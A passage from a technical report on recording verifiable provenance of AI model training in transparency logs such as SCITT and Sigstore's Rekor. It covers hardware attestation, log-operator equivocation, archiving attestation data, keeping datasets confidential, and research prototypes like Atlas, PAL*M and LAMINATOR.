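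A receipt does not show which threshold the service chose, because its standard fields identify the service and the position of the entry but not the policy. If the training claim is entry 17 and the holder has a copy of a policy from entry 3, the holder still has to check the log for a new policy registered between the two, which removes much of the advantage of an offline receipt. Steele and colleagues allow extra fields in a receipt's protected header, so an operator could put the policy's hash there. Similarly, Intel's verification service already includes the name and hash of the policy it applied in the tokens that Cohere's customers receive.

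An appraiser can also have bugs. The security firm IOActive reviewed Microsoft's service and the CCF code beneath it between April and June 2025. Its *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) reports one finding with a security impact, in the function that verifies AMD's hardware reports. A programmer had copied a block of code and not fully edited it, so the function filled two fields, the report's identifier and the hash of a signing key, from a variable it had already emptied. Any policy that compared those fields would have relied on unspecified data. IOActive rated the problem medium risk and confirmed that Microsoft had fixed it. Neither field holds the measurement, so the practical damage would probably have been small. But a bug in a log's appraiser affects every claim the log has admitted, and nobody can remove those entries. Relying parties who all use the same faulty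 library would have the same problem at first, although they could update the library and run the check again.

Strict admission can hide the dishonesty that SCITT is meant to expose. If a developer submits a claim with a quote from an unapproved image, a strict service rejects it and need not leave any public record. The developer can then try a more lenient service. A service that admitted the claim would have preserved the quote under the developer's name, where a journalist or regulator might find it.

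### Splitting the work

It would be better for the log to perform only the checks that need no outside data and for separate verifiers to do the rest. The log would check that the quote is readable, that debug mode is off, and that REPORTDATA matches the signing key and the run record. Any honest operator would get the same results from these checks, now or in ten years. They would also catch the careless error of attaching a quote from the wrong run.

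A verifier would then appraise the evidence within hours of the run and register its attestation result as a separate statement. Intel could vouch for the processor, and an auditor who had read the container's code could vouch for the measurements. If the auditor later found it was wrong, it could register a correction without casting doubt on the rest of the log. A relying party could choose which verifiers to trust. The log would include failed appraisals as well as successful ones.

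This arrangement also works with Sigstore, since a verifier can sign an in-toto statement about the checkpoint and log it in Rekor. SCITT's remaining advantage is that a transparency service can refuse claims whose evidence is missing or plainly mismatched. That is still useful, because a relying party who sees a receipt from a service that does this knows there is a quote to examine.

### Repeating the check years later

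Birkholz and colleagues require a transparency service to give auditors at least the signed statement, the policy in force at the time, and any additional data needed to authenticate the statement. For the policy above, the additional data must include the chip makers' data as it was at that time.

IANA, which maintains the internet's technical registries, lists five message types for the IETF's attestation wrapper, and they make a good checklist for an archive. IANA's *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS)* assigns each type a bit position, which is why the number 4 marked the quote as evidence in the earlier SCITT header.

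| Type | Number | What to keep for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values | 1 | The approved list, and NVIDIA's signed values for the firmware and driver |
| Endorsements | 2 | The processor's and GPU's certificate chains, revocation data, Intel's list of patch levels, and the expected identity of the quoting enclave |
| Evidence | 4 | The TDX quote and the H100 report |
| Attestation results | 8 | The verifier's signed verdict |
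| Appraisal policy | 16 | The rules that the service or verifier applied |

Intel's *SGX DCAP Caching Service Design Guide* describes how to fetch most of the Intel items. An archive should also record the time of the appraisal and the exact version of the software that performed it. If that software had a bug like the one in CCF, an auditor using a corrected version might get a different result and would need to know why.

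An auditor in 2030 cannot rely on downloading the data needed to check hardware evidence from 2026. Intel lets a verifier request a numbered version of its patch-level data, but only within the range between its current "standard" and "early" versions, so the 2026 version may no longer be available. NVIDIA reports whether a certificate is still good through an online service. Each response answers one particular request, and an auditor cannot later request the certificate's status as of March 2026.

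Certificates also expire at different times. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, each GPU's certificate is valid until the end of 9999, but the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values for the boot firmware and driver expire on October 17 and December 8, 2027. A verifier that checked every certificate against the current date in 2028 would accept the GPU's signature but reject the reference values. An auditor should instead check that the certificates were valid on the date of the appraisal, which requires a trustworthy record of that date.

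Even when the data are available, updates to them can change the verdict on an unchanged quote. Intel once found that data it had published in mid-May required a more extensive microcode update than some Ice Lake Xeon processors needed, and it planned a correction for August 8. A machine could therefore have failed in July and passed in September with the same evidence. After Intel stops issuing regular updates for a processor, the processor's data include an Intel advisory to that effect, starting with the next security update. An appraisal of an old training run with current data will then reflect the processor's age more than the run itself.

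A careful auditor would use both the data from 2026 and newer data. The 2026 data show whether the machine met the standard of the time, and newer data may reveal a flaw that nobody knew about then. If researchers discover in 2029 how to extract attestation keys from this model of processor, someone with an extracted key could forge a quote that appeared to come from the March 2026 run, because a quote has no date. The auditor could still have some confidence in a quote that entered a log in 2026, but almost none in one that first surfaced in 2030.

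Short-lived verdicts can be archived too. The tokens Intel issues for Cohere's machines are valid for only a few minutes, which suits a client deciding whether to open a connection. If a timestamp authority countersigns a token before it expires, an auditor can verify years later that it was valid at the time. Sigstore handles its ten-minute certificates the same way. To check Intel's signature, the auditor would also need a copy of the public key Intel was using when it issued the token.

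If a SCITT service tested the hardware evidence, its operator is responsible for keeping that evidence and the chip makers' data needed to check it. If the service did not test it, the developer is responsible, as is always the case with Sigstore. The developer should add the chip makers' data to the package that holds the model and its signed claims. These files are tiny compared with a model checkpoint. Rekor's own records should be easier to preserve, since version 2 starts a new log each year and archives the old one as static files, as NVIDIA explains. But if the developer fails to keep a file, those records will contain only its hash.

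### What a log entry dates

A log entry shows that a claim existed by a certain time, but not when the developer signed it or when the training took place. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of entries in a SCITT log need not match the order in which issuers signed them, unless the service's policy guarantees it. A developer could train demo-6 in January and demo-7 in March, then register demo-7 first.

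It is risky to treat the newest log entry as the current one. Suppose a developer signs a claim, finds an error before registering it, and registers a corrected version instead. Anyone who has the first version could register it later, and it would then appear in the log after the correction. Developers should therefore put a version number or a list of superseded statements in the signed part of a claim.

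The time of an entry can also be hard to establish. A SCITT receipt may omit it, and *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) does not require a time in the receipts that CCF services produce. Microsoft lists the timestamp in its receipts as optional. A relying party with access to the log may still be able to work out the latest time an entry could have been added, because the log is append-only. For example, if entry 19 has a reliable date, entry 17 was added no later than that date.

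Sigstore is stronger here, at least in version 2 of Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the time in version 1 comes from Rekor's internal clock and is not part of the data that the Merkle tree protects, so the operator could change it in the log without detection. Version 2 uses a separate timestamp authority, and Sigstore recommends that it sign over the claim's signature, so that the timestamp shows when both the signature and the file existed. A SCITT developer can get the same assurance from an outside timestamp authority, but has to arrange it separately.

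All these dates are upper limits. Suppose that on June 1 a publisher withdrew permission to train on its books, and the developer says the run finished on March 2. A timestamp from March 3 would support the developer, because the claim and the checkpoint's hash must have existed by then. A receipt from September would not help either side. The `finishedOn` field in the SLSA statement would be March 2 in both cases, but the hardware evidence could not confirm it.

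Sometimes a relying party needs the opposite limit, the earliest time the training could have happened, for example to rule out that a lab has relabelled an old model as new. The VM could fetch an unpredictable public value as it boots, such as the latest root of a busy log, and include it in the run record. Nobody could have written that record before the value existed. Whether the training also happened afterwards depends on the container's code, so the auditor who approves the container would have to confirm that it fetches the value first and cannot import a finished checkpoint.

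### Registered and still false

Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and Rekor's entries prove no more than that. Even the full policy above would catch only falsehoods that conflict with the evidence. Suppose a developer uses an approved container on a fully patched machine and adds to its claim that corpus-2 consists of licensed text. Even if corpus-2 is full of pirated novels, the quote matches the key and the run record, the GPU's firmware is genuine, and the service issues a receipt. A publisher could use the entry to show who had called the data licensed, but it would need the dataset to show that the claim was false.

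## Trust in the log operator and secrecy of training records

A Merkle tree protects a log's history only if everyone checks it against the same root. An operator who signs two roots can show an auditor one history and a customer another, and every proof they check will be valid. Birkholz and colleagues call this *equivocation* in the SCITT architecture, which forbids it but lets operators choose how to prevent it. Microsoft runs its log inside TEEs so that its staff cannot sign a second root, while Sigstore relies on outsiders to check that the log only grows. Outsiders can check only a log they have access to, so relying on them limits how much a lab can keep secret.

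### How an operator could show two histories

Suppose the developer registers an honest training claim in March, as entry 17 in a log of 20 entries, and a customer keeps the receipt. In September a publisher sues over the dataset, and the log's operator agrees to help the developer. The operator builds a new tree that keeps the other 19 entries but replaces entry 17 with a false claim that names a licensed dataset, then signs the new root. An auditor who downloads the log finds a complete tree containing the false claim. The customer's receipt still verifies, because the operator did sign the March root.

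Two signed roots for 20 entries with different values prove that the operator cheated, but only to someone who has both. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, a *consistency proof* can show whether the larger tree extends the smaller one. In the eight-entry log used earlier to explain inclusion proofs, suppose someone saved the root when there were only six entries. Leaving out the marker bytes, the two roots are:

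```
six entries:    SHA-256(h1234 ‖ h56)
eight entries:  SHA-256(h1234 ‖ SHA-256(h56 ‖ h78))
```

The proof consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The checker combines the first two to get the old root and all three to get the new one, then compares the results with the signed roots. If the operator had changed entry 3 in the meantime, it could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

SCITT services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. If a service does not offer consistency proofs, an auditor has to download the entries and rebuild the tree.

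The log operator cannot make a false claim alone, because a valid claim needs the developer's signature, but it can hide or reorder statements that issuers have signed. The danger for training provenance therefore comes mostly from an operator who cooperates with the developer, especially when the developer runs its own log.

### Microsoft's ledger

Microsoft's Signing Transparency service is the main SCITT implementation. It runs on CCF, open-source software that keeps copies of a ledger on several machines, each in a TEE. Microsoft creates the signing keys inside AMD SEV-SNP enclaves and says they never leave. The code that applies the registration policy runs in the same TEE. Someone who controls the host therefore can't sign a second root, or register a statement that violates the policy, without breaking the TEE or installing different code. The service publishes hardware evidence for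 every machine, and users can try to reproduce the production software.

A relying party then has to trust AMD's hardware, the published code and the service's initial setup. This is better than trusting the operator's staff, if someone checks the evidence. For now, the service covers only a few Microsoft products, so another company would need its own deployment of the software.

CCF has its own type of Merkle tree. In the CCF receipt profile, Birkholz and colleagues define each leaf as a hash of three parts:

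```
leaf = SHA-256(internal-transaction-hash
               ‖ SHA-256(internal-evidence)
               ‖ data-hash)
```

- `data-hash` is the hash of the signed statement, and the only part that concerns an ordinary relying party.
- `internal-transaction-hash` covers the complete ledger entry, including changes to the service's internal state. Auditors can use it to check much more than the list of statements.
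- `internal-evidence` is a value of up to 1,024 bytes that the service holds back at first. A machine with little protected memory can write an entry to disk before the other machines have agreed to it, with only the hash of this value in the leaf. Once they agree, the service reveals the value and can issue a receipt.

The profile's algorithm for verifying a receipt takes only the receipt as input and never compares `data-hash` with the statement the relying party holds. An implementation that copied the algorithm without adding that comparison would accept a genuine receipt for demo-6 attached to a claim about demo-7.

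The profile is still a draft. According to the IETF's *Review request* (2026), it had reached its fifth revision by July, and the working group had asked the IETF's steering group to publish it. The profile has had little outside security review. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-scitt-receipts-ccf-profile-01*, Sheffer (2026) found the draft simple and its security section appropriate, but said he was not an expert on SCITT or CCF.

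### Restarting with a shorter history

If most of a CCF network's machines fail, the operator can start a successor network that endorses the old ledger and continues from it. The successor has its own identity and keys. In the receipt profile, Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could start the successor from an earlier point in the ledger, leaving out later entries.

Suppose the operator restarts the 20-entry log after entry 16. The customer's receipt for entry 17 still verifies under the old service's key, but an auditor who later reads only the new ledger will not find the claim. The profile recommends that clients check whether the new ledger contains the entries for which they hold receipts. This works if receipt holders are willing to report missing entries, but if the developer holds the only receipt for a claim that embarrasses it, nobody will report that the entry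 is gone.

An operator can shorten a log in good faith. The SCITT architecture lets a service whose receipt key was stolen return to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Microsoft advises clients to track identity changes through the ledger's governance entries, which should at least make an unexplained restart visible. An auditor who keeps a copy of the whole ledger is much better able to assess a shortened log than one who keeps a few receipts.

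Microsoft also says that the service protects against rollback and that its receipts include freshness proofs, which let a verifier confirm that it has the latest version. But the CCF profile defines only inclusion proofs, which cannot show that a claim is current.

### What IOActive tested

Microsoft hired IOActive to assess the service against nine security claims, including that the ledger is immutable and that receipts guarantee inclusion. Between April 28 and June 13, 2025, IOActive's consultants read the source code of the service and of CCF, then tested a three-machine deployment on Azure. They sent the service 100,000 malformed messages, each made by flipping up to four random bits in a valid one. They also ran an automated bug-finding tool against QuickJS, the JavaScript engine that runs registration policies, and saw no reproducible crashes.

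IOActive published four findings in October 2025. Besides the error in checking AMD reports, there were three informational ones:

- A setup script downloaded a modelling tool without verifying it, but the tool was not part of the production build.
- The standard QuickJS library has a function that can run operating system commands. CCF's version disables it, and the consultants confirmed this by writing a policy that tried to use it.
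- The public interface disclosed internal details such as network addresses.

IOActive's assessment is good evidence about the code as it stood in April 2025, but weaker evidence about the service Microsoft runs, because it excluded the underlying hardware, the initial setup, and claims that depend on how an operator deploys the software. IOActive also did not verify the formal model of how CCF's machines reach agreement, although it praised Microsoft for publishing one. Microsoft summarized the assessment as confirming that the service met its security commitments, which is a broader claim than IOActive made.

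The setup creates the service's first keys, users and code. IOActive warned that someone who started the service with a compromised TEE and compromised software could later make malicious changes that looked legitimate. It recommended making the setup repeatable and verifiable. A lab that ran its own CCF ledger would need to let an outsider observe the setup, or relying parties would have little reason to trust what followed.

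### Monitors and witnesses for Rekor

Rekor's design relies on two kinds of outside parties, monitors and witnesses, and does not depend on special hardware. A *monitor* reads new entries and alerts the owner of an identity when someone uses it. A *witness* stores the last root hash it saw. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the new root hash only if the proof shows that entries were added without changing earlier ones.

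Witness signatures can protect someone who checks a claim offline. Suppose relying parties accept a root only if *k* out of *n* witnesses have signed it, and *f* of the witnesses are dishonest. A dishonest witness can sign two conflicting roots, but an honest one will sign at most one of them. The two roots can therefore have at most *n* + *f* signatures in total. Getting both accepted takes 2*k* signatures, so the operator can show two histories only if *f* is at least 2*k* − *n*. That means at least one dishonest witness under a two-out-of-three rule and at least three under a four-out-of-five rule.

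Progress on witnesses has been slow. When Sigstore released Rekor version 2 in October 2025, it said built-in witnessing would come soon. According to Sigstore's release notes, a software update on November 10 enabled the feature. But the public service still uses version 1 by default, and the release notes show only that version 2's software can work with witnesses. A relying party who wants this protection should check the bundle for witness signatures and set its software to require them. Outsiders can also witness the log separately, using a package listed on pkg.go.dev that feeds Rekor's roots to independent witness software.

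Monitoring is further along. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes the security firm's work to make Sigstore's rekor-monitor ready for production. The tool now supports Rekor version 2 and checks that certificates come from trusted authorities, and anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. Most labs would probably rather subscribe to a service than run a monitor themselves. Sigstore (2026) reported in its first-quarter update that a monitoring website was in development.

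Trail of Bits also warns that a log provides much less security if nobody monitors new entries. Monitoring the log alone reveals little about training claims. A monitor can see that something was signed with the lab's identity on March 2, but the entry contains only a hash of the claim, so the monitor cannot compare the stated dataset with an earlier one unless it also has the bundles.

Faulty client software can defeat these protections. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a flaw in older versions of Cosign, which accepted a bundle even if its Rekor entry concerned a different file, signature and key. Someone who had stolen a lab's identity could sign a false claim, attach an unrelated log entry and keep the signature out of the log. Sigstore's Go library had a related flaw. When a relying party required entries from two logs, the library counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised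 log could meet the requirement. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* lists version 1.2.0 as the fix. The missing comparison in the printed algorithm suggests that CCF's verifiers are open to the same sort of mistake.

Independent witnesses protect a public log better than a TEE does, because a dishonest operator would have to corrupt or deceive several organisations at once and nobody has to trust a chip. TEEs are more useful for a private log with few outside observers. The SCITT architecture allows operators to use both. However, a witness for a CCF ledger would currently have to read the ledger itself, because the CCF profile does not define a consistency proof.

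### When one attack breaks both the run and the log

Running the log in a TEE is partly circular when its entries are claims about other TEEs. If the same attack works on both the training machine and the machines running the log, the lab could forge the evidence and rewrite the record of it.

This possibility became more concrete in October 2025, when academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, the researchers could work out secrets from patterns in the traffic. They recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine and used it to forge TDX quotes. They also recovered a signing key from a VM under AMD SEV-SNP. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which the owner of a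 data centre has.

In the running example, the training VM uses Intel TDX and Microsoft's ledger uses AMD SEV-SNP. Using two manufacturers helps against a flaw in one company's firmware, but not much against an attack that works on both. Physical separation is the stronger barrier here, because a lab that owns its training machines still cannot open a server in Microsoft's data centre. That barrier would disappear if the lab ran both the training and the ledger on its own premises.

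Microsoft says that clients could detect a compromise of the TEE platform through its attestation. That is reasonable for outdated firmware or altered code, but doubtful for a stolen receipt key. The ledger's machines would keep producing genuine evidence with the correct measurements while the attacker used a copy of the key elsewhere to sign a second history. Only someone who saw parts of both histories would notice.

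Several guarantees survive even if both TEEs fail, because they depend on ordinary signatures and saved hashes:

| Guarantee | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The lab signed the claim | Yes, if it also signed with a key kept outside the broken TEE |
| The claim existed by a certain date | Yes, if an independent timestamp authority or witness signed before the attack |
| The entry is unchanged since someone saved a root | Yes, for whoever has the saved root |
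| Everyone sees the same history | Only with outside witnesses or full copies of the log |
| The service applied its registration policy | No, although an auditor can repeat the checks |
| The approved container produced the checkpoint | No |
| Confidential entries in the ledger stay secret | No |

The surviving guarantees still hold the lab to what it signed, but they are no longer evidence of how it trained the model. A lab can improve its position with little effort by getting a timestamp from an authority that does not use TEEs, or by registering the same statement with a second service that relies on different technology. The loss of secrecy in the last row is harder to repair, because an operator can replace a stolen signing key but can't recall training records that someone has already decrypted.

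### Four ways to keep a dataset secret

Many labs treat their training data as a trade secret, or fear that publishing a full list of it would invite lawsuits. They can still register a training claim in one of four ways.

| Method | Who can read the run record | What readers of the log see |
|---|---|---|
| Private transparency service | The operator and the auditors it admits | Everything, but few people have access |
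| Encrypted payload in a shared SCITT log | Whoever has the decryption key | Issuer, subject, time of entry and size of the record |
| Hash in a shared SCITT log | Whoever the lab gives the record to | Issuer, subject, time of entry and a hash |
| Public Rekor, version 2 | Whoever the lab gives the bundle to | Certificate identity, time and a hash |

A private service is the simplest option for auditors because they can read complete records. The SCITT architecture relies on the operator to keep submissions confidential, and makes issuers responsible for checking that the service's security suits what they submit. Sigstore logs can also be private. Red Hat, for example, sells a signing product that includes a private Rekor log and a monitor for it. Few people can see a private log, so few could notice if the operator showed different histories to different readers. The operator can reduce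 this risk by giving outside witnesses its signed roots and consistency proofs. Witnesses do not need to read any entries, so they would learn how fast the log grows but nothing about the datasets.

A lab can encrypt its training records before submitting them to a shared log and give the key to one auditor. The service can verify the signature on the encrypted payload but cannot apply rules to its contents. The log keeps the encrypted record permanently, so a key that leaks in ten years will expose a training run from 2026.

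Some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, do not tie an encrypted message to a single key. A dishonest lab could prepare one payload that decrypts to a list of licensed books under one key and to something else under another, then give different auditors different keys. In the running example, an auditor can detect this by hashing the decrypted run record and comparing the hash with the second half of REPORTDATA. Without hardware evidence, the lab should put the record's hash in the signed header.

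Logging only a hash avoids both problems, and the COSE hash envelope lets a SCITT service accept one. But outsiders may be able to guess the record and check their guess against the hash. If the lab has released the model, its base model and its container, the dataset's hash is the only unknown in the run record. A publisher with copies of 1,000 datasets that circulate online could build 1,000 possible run records, hash each one and look for a match in the log. This works only if the lab used one of those datasets unchanged, since any cleaning or reordering changes the hash.

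A lab can prevent such guessing by generating 32 random bytes, called a salt, and recording this value instead of the dataset's plain hash:

```
SHA-256(salt ‖ hash of the dataset)
```

The lab can then give the run record to every customer and the salt only to its auditor. The auditor also needs the dataset and should confirm that the container calculated the value correctly. The publisher can no longer test its suspicion this way, which may be what the lab wants.

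Public Rekor keeps the record private in much the same way, but in version 1, still Sigstore's default, the client sends the complete statement to the log's server even though the log does not need to keep it. A lab that wants to hide its dataset names from Sigstore's operators should choose version 2 or sign a statement that contains only salted hashes.

For a lab that will show its data only to an auditor, a salted hash in a shared log with witnesses is the best of these choices. The auditor should keep its own copy of the full record in case the lab later withholds the original.

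### What timing and names reveal

None of these methods hides that the lab registered something. A subject such as `urn:example:lab:demo-7` reveals to competitors that the lab has a seventh model in the series, perhaps months before release. A Sigstore certificate can reveal the name of an employee or an internal workflow. Fulcio also publishes the certificate in its own log, so that name would stay public if the lab moved the claim to a private Rekor log but still used the public Fulcio.

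Searching for such clues is easy. Although version 2 of Rekor has no search index, OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes a public database of Rekor entries that anyone can query in bulk. The database is intended for researchers who study how people sign software, but a competitor could use it to plot a lab's signing activity by month and guess when training runs ended.

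The SCITT architecture gives a similar warning about transparency services that store artifacts separately from the log. Even if the log keeps only hashes, someone who compares it with the artifact storage may learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its artifacts.

Receipts also leak information, because a standard SCITT receipt states the size of the log and the entry's position in it. The IETF's receipt standard lists log length among its privacy considerations. If a lab uses a private log only for training claims, a customer with receipts for demo-7 at entry 17 and demo-8 at entry 30 can work out that the lab registered 12 other runs in between. CCF receipts reveal the position through the list of left and right turns in the proof, though they don't state it as a number.

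A lab can make these signals harder to interpret by sharing a log with many other companies, choosing a random subject for each claim, or submitting claims in weekly batches. However, random subjects prevent relying parties from finding corrections, and weekly batches make the date of a claim less precise by up to seven days.

### Choosing which runs to register

Rejecting claims that lack a trusted receipt pressures a lab to register the models it sells, but not training runs it doesn't disclose. Some log structures can prove that an entry is absent. With such a log, an auditor could confirm that nobody had registered a second claim about demo-7, but the auditor must already know which model to check.

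Secrecy makes selective disclosure easier. The lab could register two salted hashes for the same checkpoint, one for a record that names licensed text and another for a record that names the real corpus, and decide later which record to reveal. In a lawsuit, it could reveal only the first. If both statements had the subject demo-7, an auditor would see two entries and ask for the other record. With random subjects, nothing visible would connect them. Hardware evidence makes this harder because the lab would need a valid quote for each version, but it helps only if the auditor knows the container's code and the TEE is sound.

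An auditor should therefore insist on stable subjects, at least for models that the lab sells. If the names are sensitive, the lab could use code names and tell the auditor what they refer to. A service could also require an unsalted checkpoint hash in the protected header and refuse a second claim about the same checkpoint unless the second cites the first. The hash would reveal nothing about the dataset, but anyone who later obtained the model could find out when the lab registered it.

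Finding runs that a lab wants to hide requires information from outside the log. A regulator could require labs to register every run above a certain size before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, and compare the entries with records of cloud spending or electricity use. The regulator could also ask what happened to registered runs with no published result. If a lab trained in secret on its own hardware, there would still be no trace in any log, and the regulator would have to find the machines.

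## What builders of attested systems have used

Researchers have built at least four prototypes that produce verifiable records of model training, but none registers its records with a SCITT service. One uses a format from photojournalism, two return little more than a hardware quote, and one signs in-toto records without special hardware. Microsoft registers TEE measurements in a SCITT log, but those measurements describe cloud services rather than training runs.

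### A media format in a modified log

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework from Intel Labs that tracks a model from data preparation to deployment. Developers often pay another company to run the training, so the framework treats that company, the sites that host models and the developers as potentially dishonest.

1. A client program beside the training pipeline hashes every input file and checks it against known good values in a log.
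2. The pipeline runs in a TDX virtual machine. The client verifies this environment before the run and records changes to the weights and settings during it.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs a record of the stage with a key created in the TEE.
4. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so a verifier can trace the model back stage by stage.

The signing key and the hashes work much as they do in the running example, but the record is a C2PA manifest. C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to photographs and video. Like SCITT, it uses COSE signatures, but without the issuer and subject fields that SCITT requires. Spoczynski and colleagues describe the format as extensible and interoperable, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers both models and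 training datasets. The available tools were poor at producing manifests for models automatically, so the Intel team wrote a Rust library of about 2,300 lines to do it.

Spoczynski and colleagues also had to extend the Rekor log to store C2PA manifests, check their signatures and measurements on submission, and keep only those that pass. The modified Rekor behaves much like a SCITT service with a strict registration policy. They assume that the log's operator is honest and keeps accurate reference values, so their design does not address an operator who shows different people different histories.

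The team that chose C2PA knew about both in-toto and SCITT. They suggest that in-toto could express rules about who may carry out each stage of a model's development, and they describe SCITT without explaining why they did not use it. Melara had already designed SCAI, the in-toto format that can cite hardware evidence, so unfamiliarity with in-toto cannot explain the choice. The team may have wanted a format already in use for datasets.

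### What changed when Atlas moved to the public log

Intel has since open-sourced a command-line tool, Atlas CLI. According to Intel Labs' *Atlas CLI User Guide* for version 0.3.0, the tool still writes C2PA manifests, but it can now put each one in a DSSE envelope and send it to Rekor, using Sigstore's public log by default. Users can supply their own certificate or get one from Fulcio. The log does not store the manifest, so the user has to keep it.

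This route omits the hardware check that the modified Rekor made. The tool's command for verifying a manifest against Rekor compares the hash and checks the DSSE signature but does not examine the TDX evidence. TDX support is optional, so users must build it into the tool, and it works only on some Google Cloud machines running Ubuntu.

Users following the guide also generate their signing key as an ordinary file and protect it themselves, whereas the client in the original design signs with a key created in the TEE. The guide describes no link between the key file and the TDX evidence. Without one, a relying party can't rule out that the evidence came from an unrelated machine.

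Intel Labs warns that the code of its *Atlas CLI* is unstable and not intended for production, but the tool is still useful evidence about convenience. Its developers could use Rekor, a free public log, by wrapping their manifests in DSSE, though Rekor would not apply their rules. Users who want an alternative to Rekor can store manifests in a separate Atlas Transparency Log.

### Evidence from the GPU

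Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one using BERT, a language model, and the other a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They ran the reranker on Intel Xeon processors, in versions based on two small language models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and do not publish times for individual runs, so the figure is a poor guide to the overhead on a much larger job.

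The Atlas paper identifies attestation of GPUs and other accelerators as a gap. Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but the paper leaves fuller coverage to the confidential GPUs then emerging.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) largely fills this gap for a single machine. It gives a TDX virtual machine exclusive use of an H100 and collects evidence from both chips, the same pair as in the running example. The VM and the GPU also agree on session keys before work begins, which ties later traffic to the GPU that supplied the evidence. This binding is stronger than sending the GPU a nonce and relying on the VM's code to use the same GPU for training.

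Newer hardware extends the protection to several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that combines a TDX quote with an NVIDIA report and encrypts the links between GPUs. Training across many machines is harder, because somebody has to verify each machine's evidence and the messages between machines. Atlas and PAL\*M both leave this to future work.

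### Hashing a dataset that stays on disk

A large dataset may not fit in a VM's protected memory. If the training program hashes the file and then reads it again from an ordinary disk, whoever controls the host can swap the data between the two reads. The quote would then contain the hash of the original dataset, even though the model was trained on the replacement. The running example has this weakness if the program leaves the dataset on disk after hashing it.

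*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by hashing each input file as the program loads it into protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues also support this method, but for larger datasets they hash each record as the training program reads it.

An ordinary running hash would not work well for this, because training programs usually read records in random order and every order would give a different result. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the hashes of the records together:

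```
h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)
```

Here `d₁` is the first record, and `h` turns a record and its position into a large number. The multiplication is modulo a prime (2,048 bits long in the prototype), so the result stays the same size however many records there are. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. The program hashes each record together with its position, so if the host returns record 9 when the program asks for record 4, the final value will be wrong.

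The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. The running example trains for three epochs, or passes through the data. If the program multiplied in each record on every pass, it would get the cube of the one-pass value, and a verifier would need to know the number of passes to check it. If the program hashed only the first pass, the host could change the data for the second.

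A multiset hash also won't match the SHA-256 hash that a dataset's publisher might list. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore let the VM produce a separate quote as evidence that both hashes came from the same data. Producing the quote took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of unpublished novels. At that rate, the full collection would take more than nine hours, but a developer would have to do this only once per dataset.

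### A quote with no envelope

Chantasantitam and colleagues return their evidence as a TDX quote with a token for the GPU. They specify that REPORTDATA should combine the operation's name, the requester's challenge, the input hashes and the output hashes. An implementation has to condense these into a shorter hash to fit the field.

For fine-tuning, the inputs include the base model, the dataset, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) and the training configuration, so the hardware evidence covers settings such as the learning rate. In the running example, the settings appear only in the signed claim. A developer could improve on this by adding a hash of the configuration file to the run record.

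Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp instead of a random number, so that it can also supply a date. But the requester chooses the timestamp, so a developer that makes its own request can choose a false date.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use neither in-toto nor COSE in their design. They mention that the requester could publish the result in a transparency log, but they do not build one. Their evidence could go as easily in a SCITT statement as in a SCAI report. Either way, the developer would still have to add an accountable issuer and a readable claim that gives the values behind the hashes.

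Chantasantitam and colleagues analysed the security of their protocol more formally than was done for the other prototypes. They modelled the message exchange in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and it verified their security goals. The model treats the VM and GPU as one trusted unit and excludes side channels and physical attacks. The analysis therefore supports the protocol's design but does not show that the system would resist an attack like TEE.fail.

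*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method from the company EQTY. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software initially loaded, and a session key then signs any data or code loaded for training. An auditor needs detailed logs of everything loaded to check the run. The session key serves a similar purpose to the run key in the running example. It could also sign a certificate that the model passed an automated check, without revealing further details.

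*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that wraps each training step and streams its proof certificate directly to the verifier, because the certificate is too large to keep on the training machine. Such a system could still register a hash of the certificate in a SCITT or Sigstore log.

### Deciding what a program may claim

A verifier also has to decide which claims to accept from a measured program. Laminator, which Duddu and colleagues built before PAL\*M, has a simple way to do this.

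It runs a Python script called a *measurer* in an SGX enclave, a TEE that protects one program rather than a whole VM. Separate enclaves train a model, measure its accuracy or fairness, examine a dataset and answer queries. Each one writes its result as a fragment of a model card, the structured description that developers publish alongside a model, and places a hash of the fragment in the user data of an SGX quote. The verifier receives the fragment and the quote together in JSON.

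The verifier has a template for each enclave measurement it accepts. A training enclave's template might look like this:

```
{
  "task": "fine-tune",
  "model": null,
  "dataset": null
}
```

A null allows any value, so the enclave can report whichever model and dataset it used. It can't report a different task, and the verifier rejects a fragment with an extra field such as "accuracy". The templates exclude floating-point numbers because different software may round them differently, so an enclave must write decimals as text.

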